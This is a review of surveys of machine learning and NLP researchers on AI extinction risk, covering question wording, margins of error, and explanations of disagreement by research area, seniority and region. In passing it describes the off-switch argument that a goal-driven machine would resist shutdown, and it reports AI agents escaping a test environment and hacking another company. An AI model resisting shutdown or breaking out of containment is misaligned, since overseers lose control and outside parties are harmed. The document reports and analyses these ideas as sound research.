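# Research area, seniority and region as predictors of AI risk views in surveys of machine learning and NLP researchers

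## The surveys, their questions and their overall results

Machine learning is the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, and its researchers disagree widely about whether more advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Well-known researchers' estimates of the probability run from almost zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers people see in AI, lists Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks, but LeCun's figure is at least a thousand times smaller than the other two. The list comes partly from Wikipedia and from PauseAI, a campaign group, and the people on it are not all estimating the same outcome. The exact numbers therefore deserve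 little weight, though the wide disagreement is real.

Progress in AI has not settled the debate about its risks. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, who works on keeping AI systems under human control, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of that control very soon. A year earlier, Field, Douglas and Krueger had interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it. Surveys are needed to show how opinion is spread across a field in which more than 20,000 people a year publish at the main venues, and whether it varies with research area, career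 stage or region, because 25 interviews and the statements of prominent researchers cover too few people.

### The surveys from 2016 to 2025

Much of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. According to the page *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts and outside collaborators wrote to researchers for the 2016 round who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Many questions were about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

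The 2016 survey measured views on risk indirectly, through a question reproduced in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Respondents were told to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and to divide 100% among five outcomes for its overall effect on humanity "in the long run", from "extremely good" through neutral to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability given to "extremely bad" was 5%. AI Impacts has repeated the question in later rounds, and the probability of this outcome is the closest thing to a risk estimate that spans the whole series.

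The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents said 5% or less and at least half said 5% or more. A few answers of 90% can raise the mean (the ordinary average) but barely change the median.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues sent a follow-up survey to 2,652 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS the year before, and 524 took part. They published the forecasts in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. The five outcomes had the same labels as in the AI Impacts survey, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%, against 20% for "extremely good". (The five medians add up to only 75% because each was calculated separately, and medians need not total 100% even when each respondent's answers do.) The fall in the "extremely bad" median from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019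 is poor evidence that researchers' views changed, because Zhang and colleagues had altered the definition of HLMI and reworded many of the questions, and answers in this kind of survey are very sensitive to wording.

AI Impacts ran its survey again between 12 June and 3 August 2022. It contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, because a different survey was using the other half, and received 738 responses. This round was the first in the series to include a direct question about extinction, which had two versions. The general extinction question was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humankind, and the median of its 149 answers was 5%. The loss-of-control question was about the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future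 advanced AI systems", and the median of its 162 answers was 10%.

The NLP Community Metasurvey ran at about the same time, in May and June 2022. Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics or natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. Of a target population of 6,323, 327 took part. The survey is called a "metasurvey" because researchers were asked both what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. No question required a probability. On catastrophic risk, respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement that it is "plausible" that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could lead, this century, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

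For the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts expanded the pool from two venues to six. It tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR (the leading machine learning conferences), at AAAI or IJCAI (which cover AI more broadly), or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team collected about 21,800 names and ended up with 18,459 working email addresses. It sent the main invitations on 15 October 2023, offering $50 for a survey that took about 15 minutes, and closed the survey on 24 October. The survey received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. It kept the three risk questions from 2022 and introduced the 100-year question, which adds the words "within the next 100 years" to the general extinction question.

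O'Donovan and colleagues published a still larger survey in 2025. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025 by Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, it had 53% more respondents than ESPAI 2023, which would be about 4,250 people, and a response rate of 4%. Grace also objects that the team chose whom to invite by a method outsiders cannot check and seems to have excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. These criticisms come from the leader of a rival survey, but the low response rate would be a concern whoever pointed it out.

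The 2023 round of ESPAI is the latest with known results. A fourth round dates from 2024, and Grace described its results as "coming soon" in the same October 2025 post. That post was still the newest on the AI Impacts blog in early January 2026, and its wording had not changed by June.

### What respondents said in 2023

Everyone who took ESPAI 2023 received the long-run impact question and one of three extinction questions, assigned at random. About half got the general extinction question, a quarter the loss-of-control question and a quarter the 100-year question. Nearly everyone answered both questions they received. The means and sample sizes below for the extinction questions come from the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), and the rest come from the journal version.

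| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact of HLMI: "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General extinction | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The organisers had more questions than any respondent would be willing to answer, so they showed most of them to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. This is why a question can have only 655 answers from 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Because the question was assigned at random, the 655 should resemble the other respondents in traits such as age and optimism. Random assignment doesn't correct for people ignoring the invitation, and having fewer answers makes it harder to learn about small subgroups.

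It also shows the effect of wording. Loss of control is one way that the outcome in the general question, extinction or disempowerment from AI, could come about, so nobody can consistently think it more likely than that outcome. Yet respondents who received the loss-of-control question gave a mean of 19.4%, while those who received the general question gave 16.2%. The questions were assigned at random, and a gap of that size would seldom arise by chance between groups so large. Naming a mechanism apparently makes the outcome seem more likely. The gap is not huge, but it is as big as some differences between groups of researchers, so comparing two groups is only safe when both answered the same question.

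The long-run impact question has the lowest mean of the four, possibly partly because of its format. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to human extinction left less for the others, whereas they answered the extinction questions with a single number. The categories also differ, since "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" could include disasters that leave humanity alive and in charge, while "disempowerment" could include futures in which nobody dies. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

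In one passage, Grace and colleagues describe the extinction figures in the last column as the share of people who gave *more than* 10%, but in their abstract they write *at least* 10%. The abstract must be right. The median of the 661 answers on loss of control is 10%, so fewer than half can be above 10%, but the reported share is 51%. The difference matters because 10% is a round number that many people choose.

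The median is also an imprecise measure because many respondents chose round numbers. On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On the loss-of-control question, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. A difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median because the middle response moved from one popular answer to another. Yet the median was the same on the questions where 41% and 47% gave at least 10%, a difference of six points. Groups of researchers with medians of 5% and 10% may therefore hardly differ, and groups that share a median of 5% may differ a good deal. The share above a fixed threshold, or the full distribution, is more informative.

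A majority of respondents gave a probability of at least 5% on each of the four questions, and between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%.

### Margin of error

If a survey reached a random sample of researchers, its results would still differ somewhat from the views of the whole field, by the luck of the draw. The margin of error measures how much. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual formula is

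1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and in about 95 of 100 such samples the result will land within that distance of the true share. Suppose that exactly half of all researchers would give at least 10%. With a sample of 60 people, 0.5 × 0.5 / 60 is about 0.0042, its square root is about 0.065, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.127. So the survey could easily show anything from 37% to 63%, about 13 points either way. With 1,000 people the same sum gives 3 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which means that halving it takes four times as many people.

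Differences between groups are even harder to measure, because chance affects both groups' results. With two groups of 60, their shares must differ by about 18 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Groups this small are plausible. In the largest ESPAI round with known results, 655 people answered the 100-year question, so a characteristic shared by one respondent in ten would give a group of about 65. In 2022, 149 people answered the general extinction question.

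The 36% share in the NLP Community Metasurvey, based on 327 respondents, has a margin of error of about 5 points. Like all the other margins here, this reflects only random sampling error, not possible differences in views between people who responded and people who didn't.

### Why "plausible" is not "at least 10%"

In the NLP survey, 36% of respondents agreed that a catastrophe was plausible, and in ESPAI 2023 between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of something like extinction. Because the two surveys asked different questions, these figures don't show that language researchers worry a little less than machine learning researchers in general.

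"Plausible" has no agreed probability. If two researchers both put the chance at 3%, one may call it plausible because people insure their houses against much smaller risks, while the other may keep the word for things that have a decent chance of happening. They would give opposite answers to the NLP question, but both would fall below the 10% line in ESPAI. Considering only this ambiguity, the NLP question could produce more or less agreement than a 10% threshold would, depending on how people use the word.

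The questions also describe different events. An all-out nuclear war need not end humanity or take away its control over its future, so the NLP statement sets a lower bar than the extinction questions, which should raise agreement. The statement also has a deadline, the end of the century, which should lower agreement compared with the general extinction question, which has none. It refers to *decisions* made by AI systems, which a careful reader might take to exclude a person using AI to build a weapon. Respondents to the long-run impact question were told to assume that HLMI will exist. These differences could raise or lower the results by unknown amounts, so results from one question can't be converted into results for another. Comparisons between groups within the NLP survey are fair, though, because everyone responded to the same statement.

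A more recent study shows how much the bar for a catastrophe matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts gave their judgements over several rounds. Its 272 experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a bad enough year on the stock market could meet the financial threshold. This lower bar helps explain why the result sounds far more alarming than anything in ESPAI.

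### The age of the data

The newest ESPAI results date from October 2023 and the NLP results from before the launch of ChatGPT, so they show what researchers thought then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review, still counts the 2022 and 2023 rounds among the field's major surveys because nothing has replaced them.

Progress in mathematics shows how quickly such a record can become outdated. In 2023 respondents estimated when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics "without more input from humans". The examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, or by about 2050. In April 2024 the AI Index, a yearly report on AI progress, found that AI still trailed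 humans in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, Grace and colleagues note, DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so the medal does not directly test the 27-year forecast, but it came only nine months after the survey closed.

Expert expectations have moved in the meantime, and the best evidence is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since the summer of 2025. Its strength is that it resurveys the same AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the wave of April and May 2026, in which panellists repeated a forecast from nine months before of how large AI's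 effect on society would be by 2040. On the scale they used, level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card, level 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among experts who answered both times, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' mean rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

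That shift is modest, and most panellists stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. They may also have underestimated the pace of progress. Their median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task an AI could complete with 80% reliability would be one that takes a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey wave closed.

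This does not imply that estimates of extinction risk have gone up, because the panel's question was about the size of AI's impact, and a large impact can be a good one. In ESPAI, for example, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner between 2022 and 2023 but, if anything, became slightly less worried about the worst outcome. The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

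AI researchers' views may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. In ESPAI 2023, only 35% had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two figures can suggest a shift but not measure one, because a preferred speed differs from support for a halt, and neither is a risk estimate. The patterns by research area, seniority and region may have changed less than the overall levels if every group has moved by a similar amount, but confirming that would require newer breakdowns.

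## Five explanations of the disagreement and what each predicts

People in the field have offered five main explanations of why researchers disagree so widely about the risk of extinction from AI. Sceptics may not have encountered the arguments for risk. Some researchers may learn of limits or dangers through their technical work that others miss. Researchers may favour the answer that suits their careers. Their colleagues and national debates may influence which views sound reasonable to them. Some of the disagreement may also come from the surveys themselves. All five explanations can be partly true, but they predict different patterns by research area, seniority and region, so survey results can count for or against them.

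### Familiarity with the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that scepticism may stem "more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises". "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, and alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Someone can be very good at building AI without having read about alignment. Field quotes Yampolskiy, one of the researchers most worried about AI, who says that AI researchers are usually experts in one branch, such as computer vision, and makes the comparison that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert".

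The off switch shows how unfamiliarity could matter. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell says that perhaps the most common response among AI researchers is "we can always just switch it off". He replies that a machine pursuing almost any goal will fail at it if someone turns the machine off, so a capable enough machine has a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Researchers who have never come across this argument may think the off switch removes the risk. They could still think the risk is tiny after learning of the argument, but they would need another reason.

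Sceptics, in turn, have attributed worry about AI to ignorance. Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who compared the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to the fears of weavers at the start of the industrial era: "when we don't know, our fearful minds fill in the details". Russell answers that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky also raised concerns, and that nobody could call them unqualified to discuss AI.

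Yoshua Bengio's change of mind fits the familiarity explanation poorly. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading *Human Compatible* before it was published. The book made him more aware of the risk, and he understood the argument "intellectually", but he still believed that AI research was on a good course. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 changed his mind several years later. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. By his account, he started reading more about AI safety after his concern had grown.

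If researchers who are already worried seek out the literature, surveys will show a correlation between familiarity and concern even if the reading changes nobody's mind. A better test is to give randomly chosen researchers something to read. Field did this and found no clear effect, but the passage was short, taking less than five minutes to read.

If familiarity with the arguments explains the disagreement, concern should be highest in areas where researchers need to know the safety literature for their work. The gap between those areas and others, such as computer vision, should disappear among people who know the arguments equally well. Veterans should be somewhat less concerned than newcomers. Russell credits Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) with the detailed case for taking the risk seriously, and anyone who finished training before then had to come across it later. This prediction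 is weak because veterans have also had more years to come across it. Concern should also be higher in regions where people discuss the literature more, much of which is in English.

### Technical judgement

Many prominent sceptics have heard the arguments and think them wrong. LeCun explains his doubts about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with James Manyika of Google (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He argues that an LLM can learn by predicting the next word because the number of words is limited. The physical world has far too much detail to predict that way, so a system has to learn which details to ignore. He also thinks that planning requires a "world model", which predicts the state of the world after a given action, and that a pure LLM doesn't have one. Finally, he says that developers can train a model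 on the common questions but never on all the rare ones, and that a system that seemed brilliant can produce nonsense when asked a question it wasn't trained on.

But LeCun also says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. The limits he describes therefore concern when and how that will happen, and they can't justify an estimate near zero for the long run. He needs other premises for that, and he has offered at least two. Russell quotes him as saying that AIs will have no self-preservation instinct or other destructive "emotions" unless people build them in. In Seoul in October 2026, he argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate humanity, according to a Korean report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

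Russell answers the remark about instincts by repeating the off-switch argument, that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct if surviving helps with whatever goal it has. He also rejects the idea that a distant risk can wait. He attributes this idea to Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell says that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work.

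In Seoul LeCun said that today's AI merely reproduces knowledge people have already built up, but he made an exception for mathematics and software development. Software is a large exception because AI systems are software, so one that excels at writing software can help build its successor. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt for a different reason that this would lead to superintelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in slow adoption by people, organisations and the law. An AI can't remove those limits by improving its own design. Their disagreement with Russell is mostly about how technology spreads, so someone could agree with them and still expect much faster technical progress than LeCun does.

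Technical knowledge has led others to worry. Bengio relays Geoffrey Hinton's argument that machines learning by the same principles as people will automatically become superhuman because of their hardware. Spoken language carries about 39 bits per second. Computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster, so many copies can learn in parallel and pool the results. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "none of the steps in this argument is credible". Jordan and Hinton are both experts on how machines learn, and each has heard the other's case.

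Researchers may disagree partly because their methods differ. Field cites Steinhardt's distinction between an "engineering approach" to AI safety, which starts from problems in current systems, and a "philosophy approach", which considers very advanced systems and allows thought experiments that seem implausible given today's systems. Two competent people can study the same model and disagree about risk because one is looking at its current behavior and the other is considering what later models might do.

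Professional background also affects how people interpret the same event. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the AI safety community largely saw an alignment crisis, while security practitioners largely saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. LeCun took the security view in an interview, calling the test environments "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Kapoor and Narayanan think both communities are partly right, and they admit they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

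This explanation predicts clear differences between research areas, even among people who know the risk arguments equally well. It doesn't predict which areas will be more concerned. Jordan's version implies less concern among people with engineering experience, while Hinton's implies more among those who understand neural networks best. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a third possibility from the sociology of technology, that people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. In that case specialists would give fewer answers near 0% or 100%, and their average might be no different. Region should make little difference among people who do the same work. If the spread of answers were the same in every area, contact with particular systems would explain very little. It already explains poorly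 why LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, since the three won their Turing Award for work on the same technology.

Researchers' technical judgement can also draw on their memory of earlier forecasts. Jordan, who is 70, complains that the industry went from talking about AI to artificial general intelligence and then, when that wasn't enough, superintelligence. A respondent in Field's survey dismissed one of the readings because its extrapolations resembled those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level machines from the growth of computing power. Veterans have seen more confident forecasts fail, which gives them some reason to discount new ones.

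### Career stake

Bengio, who began his research career in 1986, writes in his essay that accepting the risk means questioning "the value of our work, our own sense of value", and that human nature leads people to brush such thoughts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* he compares accepting the risk to thinking you have acted well all your life and then learning that you have been building a bomb. He describes self-deception rather than lying, and he includes himself among those it affected.

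Russell offers a harsher explanation, which is tribalism. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report by AI researchers, said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He could find no argument for the claim in the report, and suspects the researchers made it mainly from an urge to defend their field against what looked like an attack.

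Sceptics think that people who warn about AI risk also have interests that shape their views. LeCun told Axios, as reported in Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), that AI executives have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He was talking about forecasts of job losses, but the same reasoning applies when executives claim that their products could end the world. Jordan thinks that warnings bring AI companies attention, give them an excuse for missing financial targets, and let young employees feel virtuous. LeCun told Forlini that people working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has strongly emphasised risks from AI.

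LeCun also has a stake, because he founded AMI Labs, which is working on an alternative to LLMs and stands to gain if LLMs turn out to be a dead end. Bengio, by contrast, says in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", so his conclusion at least goes against his wishes. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it, a group that would include nearly all the well-known participants in this debate.

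Outsiders should be suspicious when researchers give reasons for their own views and motives for their opponents'. Russell argues for his own view but attributes his opponents' to tribalism. Jordan gives technical reasons for his scepticism but attributes the views of young people who disagree to naivety, vanity and stock options. Each may be right about the other side, but motives are hard to observe, and someone with a stake in the question can still be correct. A survey can at least compare people who have more at stake with people who have less, without assuming which side is deceiving itself.

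The clearest prediction is that senior researchers should be less concerned. Someone with thirty years of work behind them has more to lose, in reputation and self-respect, from the idea that the work is dangerous than a doctoral student who can still change topic. Concern should also be lower in areas that restrictions on powerful AI would affect most, and higher in safety research, where jobs and grants depend on other people taking the risk seriously. Region should matter little unless researchers in one country depend more on the AI industry for money than those in another.

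Confidential surveys may weaken some of these effects. A researcher who plays down risk in public to protect a grant has no reason to do so in a confidential answer, but one who is protecting a self-image still does. If a confidential survey found no difference between veterans and newcomers, that would be strong evidence against the idea that identity drives the disagreement, and weaker evidence against the idea that money shapes what people say in public. Bengio and Hinton are both veterans who became worried, but two famous people with secure positions don't show what happens on average.

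### Social setting

Cerf asked Jordan whether fear of extinction was a real concern among young researchers. Jordan said it wasn't, but that young people at the AI companies are part of a world around Silicon Valley and Berkeley where such discussions are common. He compared them to people who met in Parisian cafés in the 1920s to discuss grand ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be about as important as electricity, write that their view could be called sceptical "only in the Silicon Valley bubble".

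According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun told an audience at the VivaTech conference that the big laboratories poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so nobody can risk deviating. He thinks this produces a monoculture of people who believe that bigger LLMs lead to superintelligence. He was criticizing a belief about capabilities, but people who hold it have one more reason to take the risk of extinction seriously.

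Narayanan and Kapoor give a more general explanation, which doesn't require anyone to be foolish or dishonest. They argue that a worldview is a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of interpreting evidence that reinforce one another. For example, in their exchanges with the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world very quickly, the forecasters kept asking for a concrete picture of 2035 or 2045 and considered its absence a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor think such pictures are only meaningful to someone who already shares the forecasters' assumptions. If they are right, newcomers to either group will learn which questions to ask as well as how to answer them.

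Peers can also affect what people are willing to report. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, one person recalls feeling uneasy in an earlier survey about giving 65% to outcomes that reputable colleagues would probably put at only 10%. That person gave the honest figure anyway, but others may shift their answers towards what they think is normal, which would make each community look more uniform in a survey than it is.

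National debates may have similar effects. O'Donovan and colleagues note that controversies over new technologies can unfold very differently in different societies. If these debates influence researchers' views, researchers in different countries should give different answers even when they share a research area and career stage. But a survey that records only the continent could miss a local bubble, because "North America" includes both Silicon Valley and many universities far from it.

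The place a survey records also matters. A researcher might have earned a first degree in China and now work in California. This person's answers should resemble those of other researchers in California if current colleagues shape opinion, or those of researchers who studied in China and stayed if early surroundings matter more. A survey that asks only where respondents took their first degree would miss much of the influence of current colleagues.

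The social explanation also predicts differences between research areas, but these should follow communities rather than methods. Researchers in the same laboratory could share an opinion even if they use different methods, while those who use the same methods in another laboratory could hold quite different opinions. Seniority should matter less, though junior researchers may stay closer to local opinion because their job prospects depend on it. It would count against the social explanation if researchers in different countries and institutions gave the same range of answers to the same question.

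### Measurement

Some of the disagreement may not exist or may be much smaller than it looks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), published six months earlier, gives about 50%. Both papers drew on figures collected by PauseAI. Since published figures for one person can differ this much, the gap between two people's published estimates may partly reflect when each was asked and what the question was.

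Surveys have the same problem on a larger scale. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, and another 4% were about alignment and control. In ESPAI 2023, more than a third of the answers to each risk question gave a probability of 10% or higher. The results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But the two surveys give very different impressions of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty of their views. Asking for a single greatest worry also hides information, since it can't distinguish someone who thinks extinction is impossible from someone who ranks it second.

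A stated probability may not be a settled belief. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, another forum post, notes that researchers show little concern in public, which seems "wildly out of step" with the survey finding that half of them see a 10% chance of catastrophe from their own work. A commenter on the post doubts that the reported numbers are all-things-considered beliefs. A respondent may answer 10% because one line of argument suggests that number, without planning to act on it.

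Differences in wording can create differences between groups only if the groups interpret the words differently. That could happen between regions, because O'Donovan and colleagues offered their survey only in English, and "extremely bad" or "plausible" may sound stronger or weaker to people who learned English as adults. It could also happen between research areas, because "AI system" may suggest a chatbot to a language researcher and a robot to someone in robotics.

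Differences in who chooses to respond can make two groups with identical views look different. Suppose that 30% of researchers in both vision and language would give at least a 10% chance of extinction. In vision, concerned and unconcerned people are equally likely to answer the survey, so it shows 30%. In language, concerned people are twice as likely to answer. For every 100 language researchers, the 30 concerned ones then count double, and the survey shows 60 / (60 + 70), or 46%, which is 16 points higher than in vision. If concerned people were twice as likely to answer in both areas, the survey would show 46% for each, which exaggerates the level of concern but correctly shows no gap. So a bias towards concerned respondents can explain a difference between groups only if it is stronger in one group than in the other.

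If measurement error explains the disagreement, gaps between research areas, career stages or regions should grow, shrink or reverse when the question or the sample changes. A gap that keeps its direction across several questions and recruitment methods would be hard to dismiss as an artefact.

### The predictions side by side

| Explanation | By research area | By seniority | By region | Result that would count against it |
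|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | More concern where people read the safety literature, but no gap among the equally familiar | Somewhat less concern among veterans | More concern where people discuss the literature | Groups differ just as much when their members are equally familiar |
| Technical judgement | Clear gaps, even among the equally familiar; proponents disagree on direction | Less concern among veterans who remember failed forecasts | Little difference among people doing the same work | All areas give the same spread of answers |
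| Career stake | Less concern where restrictions would hurt most, more in safety research | Less concern among veterans | Little difference unless funding differs | Veterans are as concerned as newcomers |
| Social setting | Gaps between communities and laboratories, even where methods are the same | Little difference | Clear gaps among people of the same area and seniority | Regions give the same answers to the same question |
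| Measurement | Gaps that change with the question and the recruitment | Same | Same | The same gap appears across differently worded questions and different surveys |

Safety researchers are a poor group for testing these explanations against each other, because almost every explanation in the table predicts that they will be more concerned. They have read the arguments, they see systems misbehave in their work, their jobs depend on the risk being taken seriously, and their colleagues believe in it. Many also chose the area because they were already worried. Comparisons between other areas, such as vision and language, can reveal more.

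Regional gaps are similarly ambiguous. A researcher in Berkeley is more likely than most to have read the arguments, which fits the familiarity explanation, and also more likely to have colleagues who believe them, which fits the social one. To separate the two, a survey would need people who know the arguments well but have few colleagues who take them seriously.

If veterans are less concerned, it may be because they have a career to protect, remember forecasts that failed, or trained before the risk literature existed. Questions about familiarity with that literature can help test the last explanation. Separating the first two is harder, but two ESPAI questions could help because only one includes an instruction to assume that HLMI will exist.

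Suppose a veteran and a newcomer agree that HLMI would bring a 10% chance of extinction soon after it arrives, and that AI poses no such risk before then. The veteran, remembering old forecasts, gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving in time to cause extinction within 100 years, and the newcomer gives it 90%. The veteran should then answer 5% (0.5 × 10%) to the 100-year question, and the newcomer 9% (0.9 × 10%). Both should answer about 10% to the long-run impact question, where respondents assume that HLMI arrives. If veterans instead give low answers because they can't bear to think their work is dangerous, there is no obvious reason for the gap to close on the long-run question.

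The test is imperfect because a veteran asked to assume that HLMI will exist "at some point" may picture it arriving in the next century, with plenty of time to make it safe, and so give a low answer for reasons unrelated to pride. Attachment to one's work can also affect beliefs about timing. Before 2023, Bengio thought human-level AI was so far off that it was hard to feel threatened by it, and he now says he was "somehow looking the other way".

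## Does research area predict concern?

A researcher's "area" can mean the venues they publish at, the topic they work on, or membership of the AI safety field. These categories overlap, since the same person can publish safety work on language models at NeurIPS. The samples by venue are large but come without risk estimates, and the samples by topic are small. People in the AI safety field give high risk estimates, but many of them joined because they were already worried.

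### Publication venue

ESPAI 2023 added four venues to NeurIPS and ICML, which let AI Impacts check whether the newly included researchers thought differently. Grace and colleagues compared 1,895 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with 1,375 who had published only at the added venues. Both totals include some people who opened the survey but answered nothing. The dates at which the two groups gave HLMI a 50% chance differed by about three months. For full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the gap was about 6.3 years, which is small relative to the 93 years that respondents as a whole thought it would take. The gap was under seven months for 35 of the 38 milestones compared.

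Grace and colleagues conclude that people from the old and new venues had similar opinions. Their comparison supports this for the timing of AI progress, but it includes no risk estimates. Similar views on timing are weak evidence of similar views on risk, because respondents came to expect HLMI much sooner between 2022 and 2023 without becoming more worried.

The groups also overlap, because 529 people had published at both old and new venues. The comparison includes them in the NeurIPS and ICML group, where they make up 28% of members. If their views lie halfway between those of the two groups, including them shrinks the gap by only about a seventh, so the overlap isn't a serious flaw.

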